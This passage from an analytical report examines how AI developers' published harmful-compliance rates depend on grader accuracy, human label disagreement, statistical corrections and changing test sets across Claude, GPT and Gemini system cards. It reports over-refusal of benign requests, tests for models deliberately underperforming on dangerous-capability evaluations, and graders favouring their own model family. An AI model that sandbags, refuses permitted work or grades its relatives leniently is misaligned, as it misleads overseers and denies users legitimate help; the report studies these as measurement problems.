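All these measurements treat human labels as the right answer, but trained people often disagree about harmful responses, especially in the cases that matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used a shared rubric to rate 360 responses from four models on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.40.

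The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On one factor, they agreed less than they would have by chance, a pattern that careless scoring would not produce. Some were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized the person's culture.

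A response that gives a suicidal user a helpline number and little else might be good by the first standard and poor by the second. Averaging the two scores would give a middling rating that neither psychiatrist agrees with. Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that adding more raters won't solve the problem, and that developers should preserve the disagreement in their data.

Jafari and colleagues also cite evidence of disagreement among raters who aren't psychiatrists. In the DICES dataset, people from different backgrounds rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. They disagreed substantially, and their demographic characteristics helped predict how. A developer could therefore change which grader looks most accurate by changing who labels its responses, even if all the labellers are careful.

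Other studies of mental health found more agreement, at least on some questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety. GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.81 in four comparisons. The difference from the psychiatrists' results may be due to the questions, since it is easier to settle whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts than whether it struck the right balance between warmth and caution.

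*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) compares how well an automated grader agrees with clinicians and how well clinicians agree with each other. In the study, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's messages were. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the grader, and 0.41 between two clinicians. The researchers conclude that the grader was at least as reliable as another clinician.

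That conclusion is reasonable, but a grader could achieve more than 0.41. Each clinician's rating reflects both the clinicians' shared opinion and some personal variation. If the personal variation is independent, the correlation between two clinicians (0.41) is the square of each one's correlation with the shared opinion, so each clinician's correlation with the shared opinion would be √0.41, or 0.64. A grader that captured the shared opinion perfectly would therefore have a correlation of 0.64 with an individual clinician, so 0.49 leaves room for improvement. The correlation would also stay the same if the grader rated every message two points too leniently, though that error could greatly change a pass rate.

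The same reasoning applies to percentages. Suppose that two clinicians agree 74% of the time, the middle of OpenAI's range, that they make errors independently, and that each is equally accurate on good and bad responses. Each would then be right about 85% of the time. A perfect grader would appear to be wrong in about 15% of cases when checked against one clinician, but in only about 6% when checked against the majority verdict of three. Part of the difference between studies may therefore come from the number of people who labelled each response.

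*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found that graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, both on exact scores and on the simpler choice between safe and unsafe. Three annotators and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored 80 samples under 20 safety principles. But the researchers usually averaged the two models' scores, which removes some of the variation that an individual person's scores still contain. Many of the 1,600 comparisons were probably also easy, because a response about weapons, for example, seldom raises a question about intellectual property.

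The calculation with the 74% assumes that each response has a right verdict, which clinicians sometimes miss. If they disagree because they have different ideas of good care, a majority vote shows which idea is more common in the group. A grader can learn to reproduce that vote and so raise its agreement score, but a different group of equally qualified clinicians might fail some of the responses the grader passes.

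Developers can reduce this problem by agreeing on rules before they collect labels. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents about mental health, clinicians held calibration sessions and found it difficult to agree on how cautious a response should be. They concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective and tried to establish workable standards. They then judged which rules applied to each conversation, and whether the chatbot had met them, before seeing the automated result, so that the grader's verdict could not influence theirs. Agreement measured this way shows how well a grader follows one group of clinicians' standards, and another group could have chosen different ones.

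## How do a grader's mistakes change the published rate?

A reported rate of harmful compliance counts the harmful responses that the grader caught and the acceptable ones that it flagged by mistake, but not the harmful ones that it missed. A developer that knew how often its grader made each kind of mistake could calculate the true rate from the reported one. The calculations below treat careful human labels as correct, although people make mistakes too.

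### From the true rate to the reported rate

If π is the true rate of harmful compliance and p is the rate that the grader reports, then on average

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term covers the harmful responses that the grader catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Solving for π gives the corrected estimate:

π = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

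Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model-based graders.

If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 catches 80% of them, or 1.6% of all responses. It also wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable responses, which adds 0.98 percentage points, so the developer reports 2.58%. Subtracting the false positive rate (0.01) and dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.79) recovers the true rate: (0.0258 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79 = 0.02.

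If the next model has a true rate of only 0.5%, the developer reports about 1.40%, so a 75% fall in harmful compliance looks like a 46% fall. If the true rate instead stays at 2% but the grader's sensitivity drops to 0.60, the reported rate falls from 2.58% to 2.18%, so harmful compliance appears to have fallen by 16% when it hasn't changed. Sensitivity could drop because the developer switched graders, or because the new model's harmful responses are subtler and the same grader misses more of them.

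| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 2% | 2.58% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.40% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0% | 1.00% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 2% | 2.18% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 2% | 3.56% |

With the original grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 4.8%. The reported rate is too high for models with a lower true rate and too low for models with a higher one, so models look more alike than they are. If the grader is equally accurate on two models, the reported difference between them is 79% of the true difference, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.79. A grader this accurate would also shrink the differences that Google publishes, turning a true change of 0.13 points into a reported change of 0.10.

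### False alarms and rare harm

Losing one point of specificity raised the reported rate in the table by almost one point, while losing 20 points of sensitivity lowered it by only 0.4 points. When harm is rare, nearly all responses are acceptable, so even a small false alarm rate produces many flags.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses model-based graders to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violating and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. If the grader also catches 90% of the violating views, the measured rate is about 0.19%, which is 90% too high. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to minimize false alarms, as long as the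 grader still catches enough violations. Anthropic makes the opposite choice in its strict grading of single requests.

A low published rate limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised. Fable 5.1's failure rate on claude.ai was 0.47%. As long as most of the responses really were acceptable, the grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.47% of them, so its specificity was at least about 99.5%. But every flag could still have been a mistake, and the rate puts no useful limit on the share of harmful responses that the grader missed.

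### Why raw agreement misleads

A grader that passes every response can still have high raw agreement, as in the earlier example, and its agreement rises as harmful responses become rarer. The table compares such a grader with the two versions of the grader above on 1,000 responses, 20 of them harmful.

| Grader | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
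| Always "acceptable" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.99 | 12 of 20 | about 10 | 98.2% | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.99 | 16 of 20 | about 10 | 98.6% | 0.69 |

The best of these graders is only 0.6 points ahead of the useless one on agreement. Kappa separates them better, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes, so a developer needs sensitivity and specificity to correct a rate. The correction can't be applied to the grader that always answers "acceptable", because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for that grader. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J, and the closer it is to zero, the more the correction magnifies any error in its inputs.

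### What the error bars cover

Most error bars in safety reports appear to cover sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of prompts and responses. Anthropic's margins for its single-request results are often a few tenths of a percentage point or less. The margin is ±0.16 points for Opus 5 on the API and ±0.08 for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, but ±0.73 for Fable 5.1 on the API. Anthropic doesn't explain the margins alongside these results, but ±0.08 is about what sampling alone would give with 28,000 independent responses. That fits the tens of thousands of prompts per model that Anthropic described in 2025.

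Testing more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. If the true rate is 2% and the reported rate is 2.58%, a 95% interval based on 1,000 responses extends about 1 percentage point either way and includes the true rate. With 10,000 responses, the interval narrows to roughly 2.3% to 2.9% and no longer includes it. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at the few points where the grader's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Intervals that also allowed for uncertainty about the grader contained it about 95% of the time.

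Rerunning the test doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes either. Zhou and colleagues sent 370 harmful prompts to two models five times each, at the lowest randomness setting. DeepSeek-V3's wording changed in 98% of the repeats, but the grader's verdict on whether a response was unsafe never changed for either model. An error bar based on these repeats would have had almost no width, although a second grader disagreed with about 5% of the first one's verdicts in a separate check. It would also exclude the effect of how the prompts were worded. When the researchers rephrased or translated the prompts, 5% to 13% of those that had originally received safe responses got an unsafe response to at least one new version.

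Grader error could also explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API, which is too large for the published margins to explain. A false alarm rate about 1.7 points higher for Fable 5.1 would produce the entire gap.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

To correct a rate, a developer needs a calibration sample, which is a set of responses that both people and the grader have labelled. The simplest design is a random sample of the tested model's responses, including ones that the grader passed. The developer can then estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity and use the formula above.

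It is hard to estimate sensitivity and specificity precisely enough to correct the rate. Suppose people label 3,000 responses and find 60 harmful. Those 60 are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 10 percentage points. The other 2,940 are enough to estimate a specificity of 99% to within about 0.4 points, but the uncertainty in specificity alone would let the corrected rate fall anywhere from about 1.6% to 2.4%. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues size their validation samples mainly by the number of acceptable items.

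Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It subtracts the human rate from the grader's rate in the calibration sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the full set. If people mark 2.00% of the sample harmful and the grader marks 2.57%, the grader's rate is 0.57 percentage points too high. A rate of 2.60% on the full set therefore becomes 2.03%.

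A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the full set − grader's rate in the sample)

When the grader predicts the human labels poorly, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on those labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples even the plain version is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, they show that no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ under their assumptions.

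The table shows how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label to estimate the true rate to within a quarter of its value, with 95% confidence. The figures come from applying these papers' formulas to the grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of further responses.

| Method | True rate 2% (±0.5 points) | True rate 0.5% (±0.125 points) |
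|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3,000 | 12,200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3,200 | 42,000 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2,100 | 26,700 |
| PPI++ | 1,500 | 9,500 |

PPI++ halves the number of human labels needed when the true rate is 2%, but saves less than a quarter when it is 0.5%. At that lower rate, the other two corrections are worse than ignoring the grader, because about 70% of its flags are false alarms. Raising the grader's specificity to 99.9% would reduce the number of labels PPI++ needs at 0.5% from 9,500 to about 4,400. These totals are for estimating one overall rate. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas, and estimating a separate rate for each would take about 24,000 labels in total with PPI++ if every true rate were 2%.

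A developer may only want to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this. The test calculates the rate the grader would report if the true rate were at the limit, then requires the reported rate to be far enough below that figure to allow for uncertainty in both samples. With the same grader, a limit of 2% would become 2.58% before that allowance. The method can certify safe models more reliably than human labels alone, but only if the grader is accurate enough, and this grader narrowly fails the paper's condition for accuracy at 2%. One of the paper's main demonstrations uses a limit of 25% and 100 human labels. At a true rate of 2%, 100 random labels would include only about two harmful responses, and the researchers acknowledge that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures.

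#### Labelling the most informative responses

Labeling a random sample wastes most of the labels on obviously acceptable responses. A developer can instead label a larger share of the flagged responses and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to match the full set. For the grader in the table, the best split would reduce the number of labels needed to about 860 at a true rate of 2% and 3,500 at 0.5%. But in both cases, people would find only about three harmful responses among those the grader had passed, so finding one more or one fewer would substantially change the estimate of how many it missed.

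Pinterest chooses which items to label partly by a risk score from a separate model. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as choosing by views alone. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and weighting prevents the risk score from biasing the result. But in a simulation, a much stronger preference for risky items made the uncertainty 2.9 times as large as it was with Pinterest's usual setting. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) finds that combining this kind of selection with fixed quotas for different groups of items requires fewer labels than either technique alone.

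#### Reusing labels for a new model

Developers release models often, so they may want to reuse one labelled calibration sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the older correction has an advantage here, because it still works if the share of harmful responses differs between the calibration sample and the test. Suppose half of the calibration sample is harmful. Our example grader would flag 40.5% of it, 9.5 points too few. Plain prediction-powered inference would add those 9.5 points to the reported 2.58%, giving 12.1%, while the older correction would still give 2%.

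But the older correction requires the grader to be equally accurate on both models. In the earlier example, sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and the reported rate fell to 2.18%. A developer that corrected this figure with the old sensitivity would get 1.49%. The true rate is still 2%, so the correction would increase the false improvement from 16% to 25%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with graders that checked answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with a shared calibration sample increased the false deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J for Gemma was 0.09, far below the 0.79 in the examples here, so a good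 safety grader should cause less distortion. On mathematics questions, the graders' accuracy did not differ detectably between the two models, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap even though the models were practically tied.

Fiedler recommends using a separate calibration sample for each model where possible, which doubles the labelling needed to compare two models. Fiedler also asks evaluators to publish the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with the uncertainty in each, and to state the size of the calibration sample and what the error bars represent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could add this information to their safety reports without revealing their rubrics.

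#### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods inherit mistakes from the human labels. If people miss a tenth of the harmful responses and make no false alarms, a true rate of 2% becomes 1.8%, even if the grader's output is perfectly corrected to match their labels. People also tend to miss a larger share of positive cases when those cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studies the labelling of medical images, notes that annotators who see a similar share of positives can develop the same bias. Adding more annotators would not remove a shared bias.

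### Using several graders

A developer can also have three graders vote on each response to reduce mistakes before it calculates the rate. If each grader had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and they made mistakes independently, the majority vote would catch about 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag only 0.03% of acceptable ones. This would require three times as much grading.

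Real graders share many of their mistakes. Dobi and colleagues tested a panel of three models on two policy areas. In one area, the panel's false alarm rate only matched that of its two best members, though it would have been lower if the models' mistakes were independent. The panel still caught more violations than either of those members. A majority vote of three human reviewers also did better than a single reviewer, so Pinterest checks its graders against such a vote.

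In adjudication, a person reviews the cases on which graders disagree. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of two graders, that person would have read 12 of 250 responses. At the same rate, a test with 50,000 responses would require reading about 2,400. Most of the human effort would go to difficult cases, but nobody would read the 224 responses that both graders passed.

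## Can scores from different model generations be compared?

Two models' scores can be compared directly only if the developer used the same prompts, grader and settings for both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all change their tests between releases, so a new model's score usually can't be compared with the one in an older model's safety report. If the developer retested the older model for the new report, it is safer to use that score.

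Using a score from an earlier test can reverse a conclusion. On Anthropic's February 2026 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of benign requests, slightly less than the 0.83% its predecessor, Opus 4.5, refused when retested on the same prompts. But Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and comparing Opus 4.6 with that figure would suggest that over-refusal had tripled.

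### OpenAI: replacing saturated tests

In December 2024, OpenAI tested o1 on two of its own sets of harmful requests, called Standard and Challenging. The Standard set was already saturated, meaning that nearly every model scored close to the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.99 on it and o1 scored 1. On the Challenging set, GPT-4o scored 0.713 and o1 scored 0.92, a large difference that the Standard scores did not show.

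By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI considered the Standard set too saturated to measure small changes in safety. It published results for both that set and the newer Production Benchmarks, told readers to expect lower scores on the Production Benchmarks, and said it would soon stop publishing Standard set results. The model o4-mini scored 0.724 in one hate category of the Production Benchmarks, and GPT-4o scored 0.713 on the whole Challenging set. These scores can't be compared, even though they are close, because they come from different tests and one covers only a single category.

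In September 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on the Production Benchmarks without the Standard set and used the safe completion rate in place of not_unsafe. It warned against comparing the results directly with most scores in earlier cards, partly because its policies change. If OpenAI starts to disallow something it used to permit, the same responses will get a lower score even if the grader never makes a mistake.

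Replacement tests can saturate too. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced new tests of whether users can override a model's higher-priority instructions, and Astra already scores 99.99% on them.

### Anthropic: new languages, subjects and graders

Anthropic describes its changes in more detail. The table lists the main ones that affected its test of single harmful requests.

| System card | Change |
|---|---|
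| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Five languages added to English |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hindi and prompts about high-yield explosives added; separate harder set introduced |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Illegal substances added; disordered eating separated from self-harm; two child safety sets merged |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Grader changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Violence prompts replaced; Mythos and Fable models reported only with thinking on |
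| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | No specific change described |

The list may be incomplete. Since April, Anthropic has attributed shifts in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates", a phrase it doesn't explain.

The languages added in November changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. In English, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 had a higher harmless response rate than Opus 4.1 (99.31% versus 98.76%). Across all six languages, Opus 4.1 had the higher rate (99.14% versus 98.87%).

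By then, Anthropic considered the test nearly saturated, so it tried to build a harder one. The original had 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the experimental version, Anthropic generated 140,000 prompts in English, half harmful and half benign, across 14 policy areas. It reworded harmful requests to make their intent less obvious and gave benign ones elaborate justifications.

The harmful half turned out to be barely harder than the original test. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%, compared with 99.64% on the original, and Sonnet 4.5 did better than it had on the original. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 percentage points, or about 70 responses in 70,000. This difference was statistically significant because the set was so large, but Anthropic examined the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety between the two models.

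The models did differ on the new benign requests, and the order of their refusal rates reversed. With the original English prompts, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of benign requests and Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%. With the new ones, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed justification as a sign of deception, which had not shown up with the original prompts.

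Adding a new subject lowered scores more than disguising the wording of requests did. When Anthropic added requests about illegal substances in April, Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of them, while Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%.

The change of grader in May, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, also confirms that a Claude model was grading these responses at the time, which is not clear from the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 tended to give scores near the ends of the rubric's scale. Opus 4.6 uses the middle of the scale more, so it catches moderate violations that Sonnet 4 may have passed.

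### Google: adding up differences

Google publishes only differences between models, so a reader has to add them up to follow a trend. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the five published changes in text violations add up to a fall of 7.58 points. But Google revises its evaluations between model cards, so this total combines results from different versions of the test. If Google switched to prompts that provoked half as many violations, for example, later differences would tend to shrink even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

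### The same Claude model in successive cards

Anthropic retests some older models for each new card, so one model can have several published scores. The table shows harmless response rates for single requests, as percentages. Where Anthropic reports results both with and without the claude.ai system prompt, the table gives those without it.

| Model | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 | Sept 2026 |
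|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78 | 99.69 | – | – | – | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.31 | 98.70 | – | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.87 | 97.95 | – | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 99.64 | 99.27 | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 98.53 | 98.18 | 97.71 | – |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 97.84 | 97.23 | 95.86 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | – | – | – | 97.98 | 97.46 | – |
| Fable 5 | – | – | – | – | 96.94 | 96.94 |
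| Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | – | – | 94.67 |

Each row covers a single model, so any shift in its scores must come from the prompts, the grader, the settings or chance. No score in the table rises from one card to the next. These causes can be partly separated because different changes have different effects.

#### November to February: new prompts

Sonnet 4.5's failure rate rose from 1.13% to 2.05%. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since even Opus 4.5's small fall of 0.09 percentage points is larger than its two margins of error (±0.03 and ±0.04) added together.

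Anthropic attributed the shifts to the new prompts and languages. Its results by language largely rule out Hindi as the cause, because Sonnet 4.5 also averaged 97.95% across the six original languages. The explosives prompts are a more likely cause. To explain the shifts, Sonnet 4.5 would have had to fail about 15% of those prompts and Opus 4.5 less than 2%, assuming explosives were one of 15 equally weighted policy areas. Those rates are plausible, but Anthropic didn't publish separate scores for explosives.

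#### February to April: new subjects

Opus 4.6's score on the main test fell from 99.64% in February to 99.27% in April, when the test had new subjects. Its score on the harder set, which Anthropic reran in April with fewer prompts but no other changes, barely moved, from 99.18% to 99.19%. A stricter grader would probably have lowered both scores, so the new subjects are the more likely cause of the drop on the main test.

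Failures on illegal substances may not explain the whole fall in Opus 4.6's overall score. If all 16 policy areas had equal weight, a failure rate below 5% in that area would have lowered the score by less than 0.3 points. Opus 4.6 also failed 1.45% of the time on the new disordered eating prompts, which could explain some of the rest.

#### April to May: a new grader

The failure rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview both rose by about a quarter after the grader changed. This fits Anthropic's account that the new grader catches more moderate violations, although routine updates may also have contributed.

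The effect varied by subject, so no single adjustment would convert scores from the old grader into scores from the new one. On disordered eating, both models' harmless response rates fell by about 1 point. On suicide and self-harm, both rose by about 0.2 points, which could be chance. Over-refusal barely changed for either model, even though Anthropic replaced the grader for that test too. This may be because it is easier to tell whether a model refused than whether its response was harmful.

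Scores for conversations with a simulated user changed much more. On suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview's appropriate response rate was 94% in April and 54% in May. Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 76% to 70%, which put it ahead of Mythos Preview. Between the two cards, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the grader, and had recalibrated a few rubrics. It found the new simulated user noticeably more persuasive and the new grader slightly stricter. The margins of error (±7 and ±14) are far too small to explain Mythos Preview's 40-point fall, but the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

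#### May to June: new prompts and new settings

Mythos Preview's score fell by 1.37 points, compared with 0.47 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.52 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested all three models on the new violence prompts, which it had refocused on planning and logistics. But for Mythos Preview, it also switched from averaging results with and without thinking to reporting only results with thinking. It kept the average for the other two models.

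In April, Mythos Preview scored 97.35% with thinking and 98.33% without it. If that gap stayed the same, the change in reporting would explain about 0.5 points of the fall. Judging by the other two models, the violence prompts would explain about another 0.5 points. The remaining 0.4 could be partly chance, or Mythos Preview may have done unusually badly on the new prompts.

Thinking raised Opus 4.5's score from 99.70% to 99.85% but lowered Mythos Preview's, so it may not raise Fable 5.1's. If it lowers Fable 5.1's score, the difference in settings may explain part of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

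#### June to September: an unchanged score

Fable 5 has the same score and margin of error in the June and September cards, 96.94% ± 0.21, and Mythos 5's score and margin are also unchanged. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all four numbers, so Anthropic probably reprinted the June results. If so, the September table's comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is sound only if the test didn't change in between.

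Fable 5's score on claude.ai did rise, from 98.51% to 99.54%, possibly because of a later system prompt. Anthropic had warned in June that it updates system prompts and classifiers separately from its models, and that the claude.ai results were a snapshot. The over-refusal rate there also rose, from 0.49% to 0.59%, which could happen if the newer prompt called for more caution.

### From 99.78% to 94.67%

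Anthropic's reported failure rate rose from 0.22% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, a factor of about 24. At face value, Anthropic's models became far more willing to help with harmful requests in ten months.

No model has a score from both months, so the two months can be compared only through models tested in between. One way is to add up how much the scores of unchanged models shifted from card to card, then attribute the rest of the 5.11 points to differences between models within the same card. Statisticians link price indexes in a similar way when the basket of goods changes. The result depends heavily on which models are used as links.

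| Models used as links | Shift in measurement | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Fable 5 | 1.28 points | 3.83 points |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 | 2.44 points | 2.67 points |
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 | 3.27 points | 1.84 points |

Changes in measurement account for a quarter of the gap by the first route and almost two-thirds by the third. The estimates differ because the changes did not affect all models equally, as new prompts lower a model's score most where that model is weak.

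All three methods suggest that some of the decline is real. They imply that Opus 4.5 would have scored between about 96.5% and 98.5% on the September test, so it would probably have scored higher than Fable 5.1. This is a rough guess, because none of the six cards contains a score for Opus 4.5 on illegal substances, which caused many of Fable 5.1's failures. If Opus 4.5 had failed a quarter of those requests, as Mythos Preview did, that subject alone would have lowered its score by about 1.6 points.

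The September results show only that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed Anthropic's current test more often than the four other models in that table, by 1.67 to 2.42 percentage points. In the November results, Opus 4.5 passed almost everything on an easier test with a more lenient grader, so the factor of 24 has no useful interpretation. Using Fable 5.1's claude.ai score of 99.53% instead would reduce the gap to 0.25 percentage points, but would probably add a system prompt to the other differences.

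### Testing older models again

The sound way to compare model generations is to retest older models on the new prompts, with the new grader and the same settings, and to compare only scores from that round of testing. For instance, when Anthropic retested Mythos Preview in June, it scored 95.86%, about 1 point worse than Fable 5's 96.94% that month. Using Mythos Preview's April score of 97.84% instead would have suggested that Fable 5 was worse. Even the June comparison assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models.

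Developers could also make the effects of their changes easier to separate. When Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the grader, it could have had both models grade the same stored responses and published both rates. Any difference would have come entirely from the grader, and people could have read the responses on which the verdict changed. This works even if the model that wrote the responses has been retired, as long as the developer has kept them. When a developer replaces its prompts, it can report results on both the old and new sets for one release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

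#### Updated and missing models

The same model name can refer to different versions. OpenAI notes that the scores it reports for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. These scores are useful to someone deciding whether to switch from the current version of an older model to a new one. But when an older model's score changes from one OpenAI card to the next, the change can reflect an update to the model as well as a change in the test, so the analysis of the Claude scores can't be repeated with OpenAI's.

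Older models also disappear from the tables. None of the Claude models above has scores in more than three of the six cards. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't test it again, although the developer can if it has kept the model's weights.

#### Uneven samples

Even within one table, a developer may not have given every model the same test. In Anthropic's September results, Fable 5.1's margin of error is more than four times as large as Opus 5's. If the margins reflect only sampling error, they imply about 3,600 independent responses from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. Anthropic may have tested Fable 5.1 on far fewer prompts, or calculated the two margins differently. If it used a smaller set of prompts with a higher proportion of drug questions, for example, part of the gap between the two models' scores would come from the mix of prompts.

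#### Prompts that earlier models failed

For its Production Benchmarks, OpenAI chose prompts that existing models handled badly. This keeps a test from becoming saturated but can put the older models at a disadvantage. If an old model and a new one each fail 200 of the same 10,000 prompts, with only 50 failures in common, both score 98% on the full set. But on a test made up of the old model's 200 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 75%. A test made up of the new model's failures would reverse the scores.

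The choice of prompts can also count against a new model. Anthropic added a category on illegal substances in the card for Mythos Preview. The model did much worse in it than Opus 4.6, and this accounts for almost all of the 1.4-point gap between the two. On the harder set, which had no questions about illegal substances, they scored 99.14% and 99.19%. A developer could reduce both kinds of bias by selecting difficult prompts without looking at any one model's failures, or by drawing equally on the failures of several models, including the new one.

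## Are models scored by graders from their own family, and does it matter?

Retesting an older model gives a fair comparison only if the grader is equally accurate on both models, and a grader may be less accurate on models from its own family. Here, models belong to the same family if the same company developed them. Claude models have graded other Claude models on harmful requests, and on at least one other test a Claude model graded itself. OpenAI and Google don't name their graders for harmful requests, so a family connection is reasonable to presume but unconfirmed.

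The table lists cases where a system card names the grader, and two where it doesn't. The tests for deliberate underperformance check for signs that a model held back on tests of dangerous abilities.

| Test | Grader | Models graded |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims, August 2025 | o3 | GPT-5 models |
| Disallowed content, August 2025 | Not named | GPT-5 models |
| Factual questions, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models |
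| Political even-handedness, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 and other Claude models |
| Deliberate underperformance, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Deliberate underperformance, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| Harmful requests, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Harmful requests, September 2026 | Not named | Fable 5.1 and other Claude models |

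WebArena, an outside benchmark of tasks on websites, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 for part of its grading. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on WebArena, it replaced GPT-4 with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the grading prompt.

### How a grader could favour its relatives

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs too favourably. It can arise because the grader recognises the text, because it shares the tested model's blind spots, or because the tested model was trained on data that the grader's family produced.

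#### Recognising its own text

In a 2024 paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge news summaries written by the models themselves, by other models and by people. GPT-4 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries more often than expected by chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for that text also grew.

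These models are now several generations old, and they were judging the quality of summaries. A grader that gives higher scores to its own news summaries may still flag its own instructions for making a weapon.

#### Sharing the same blind spots

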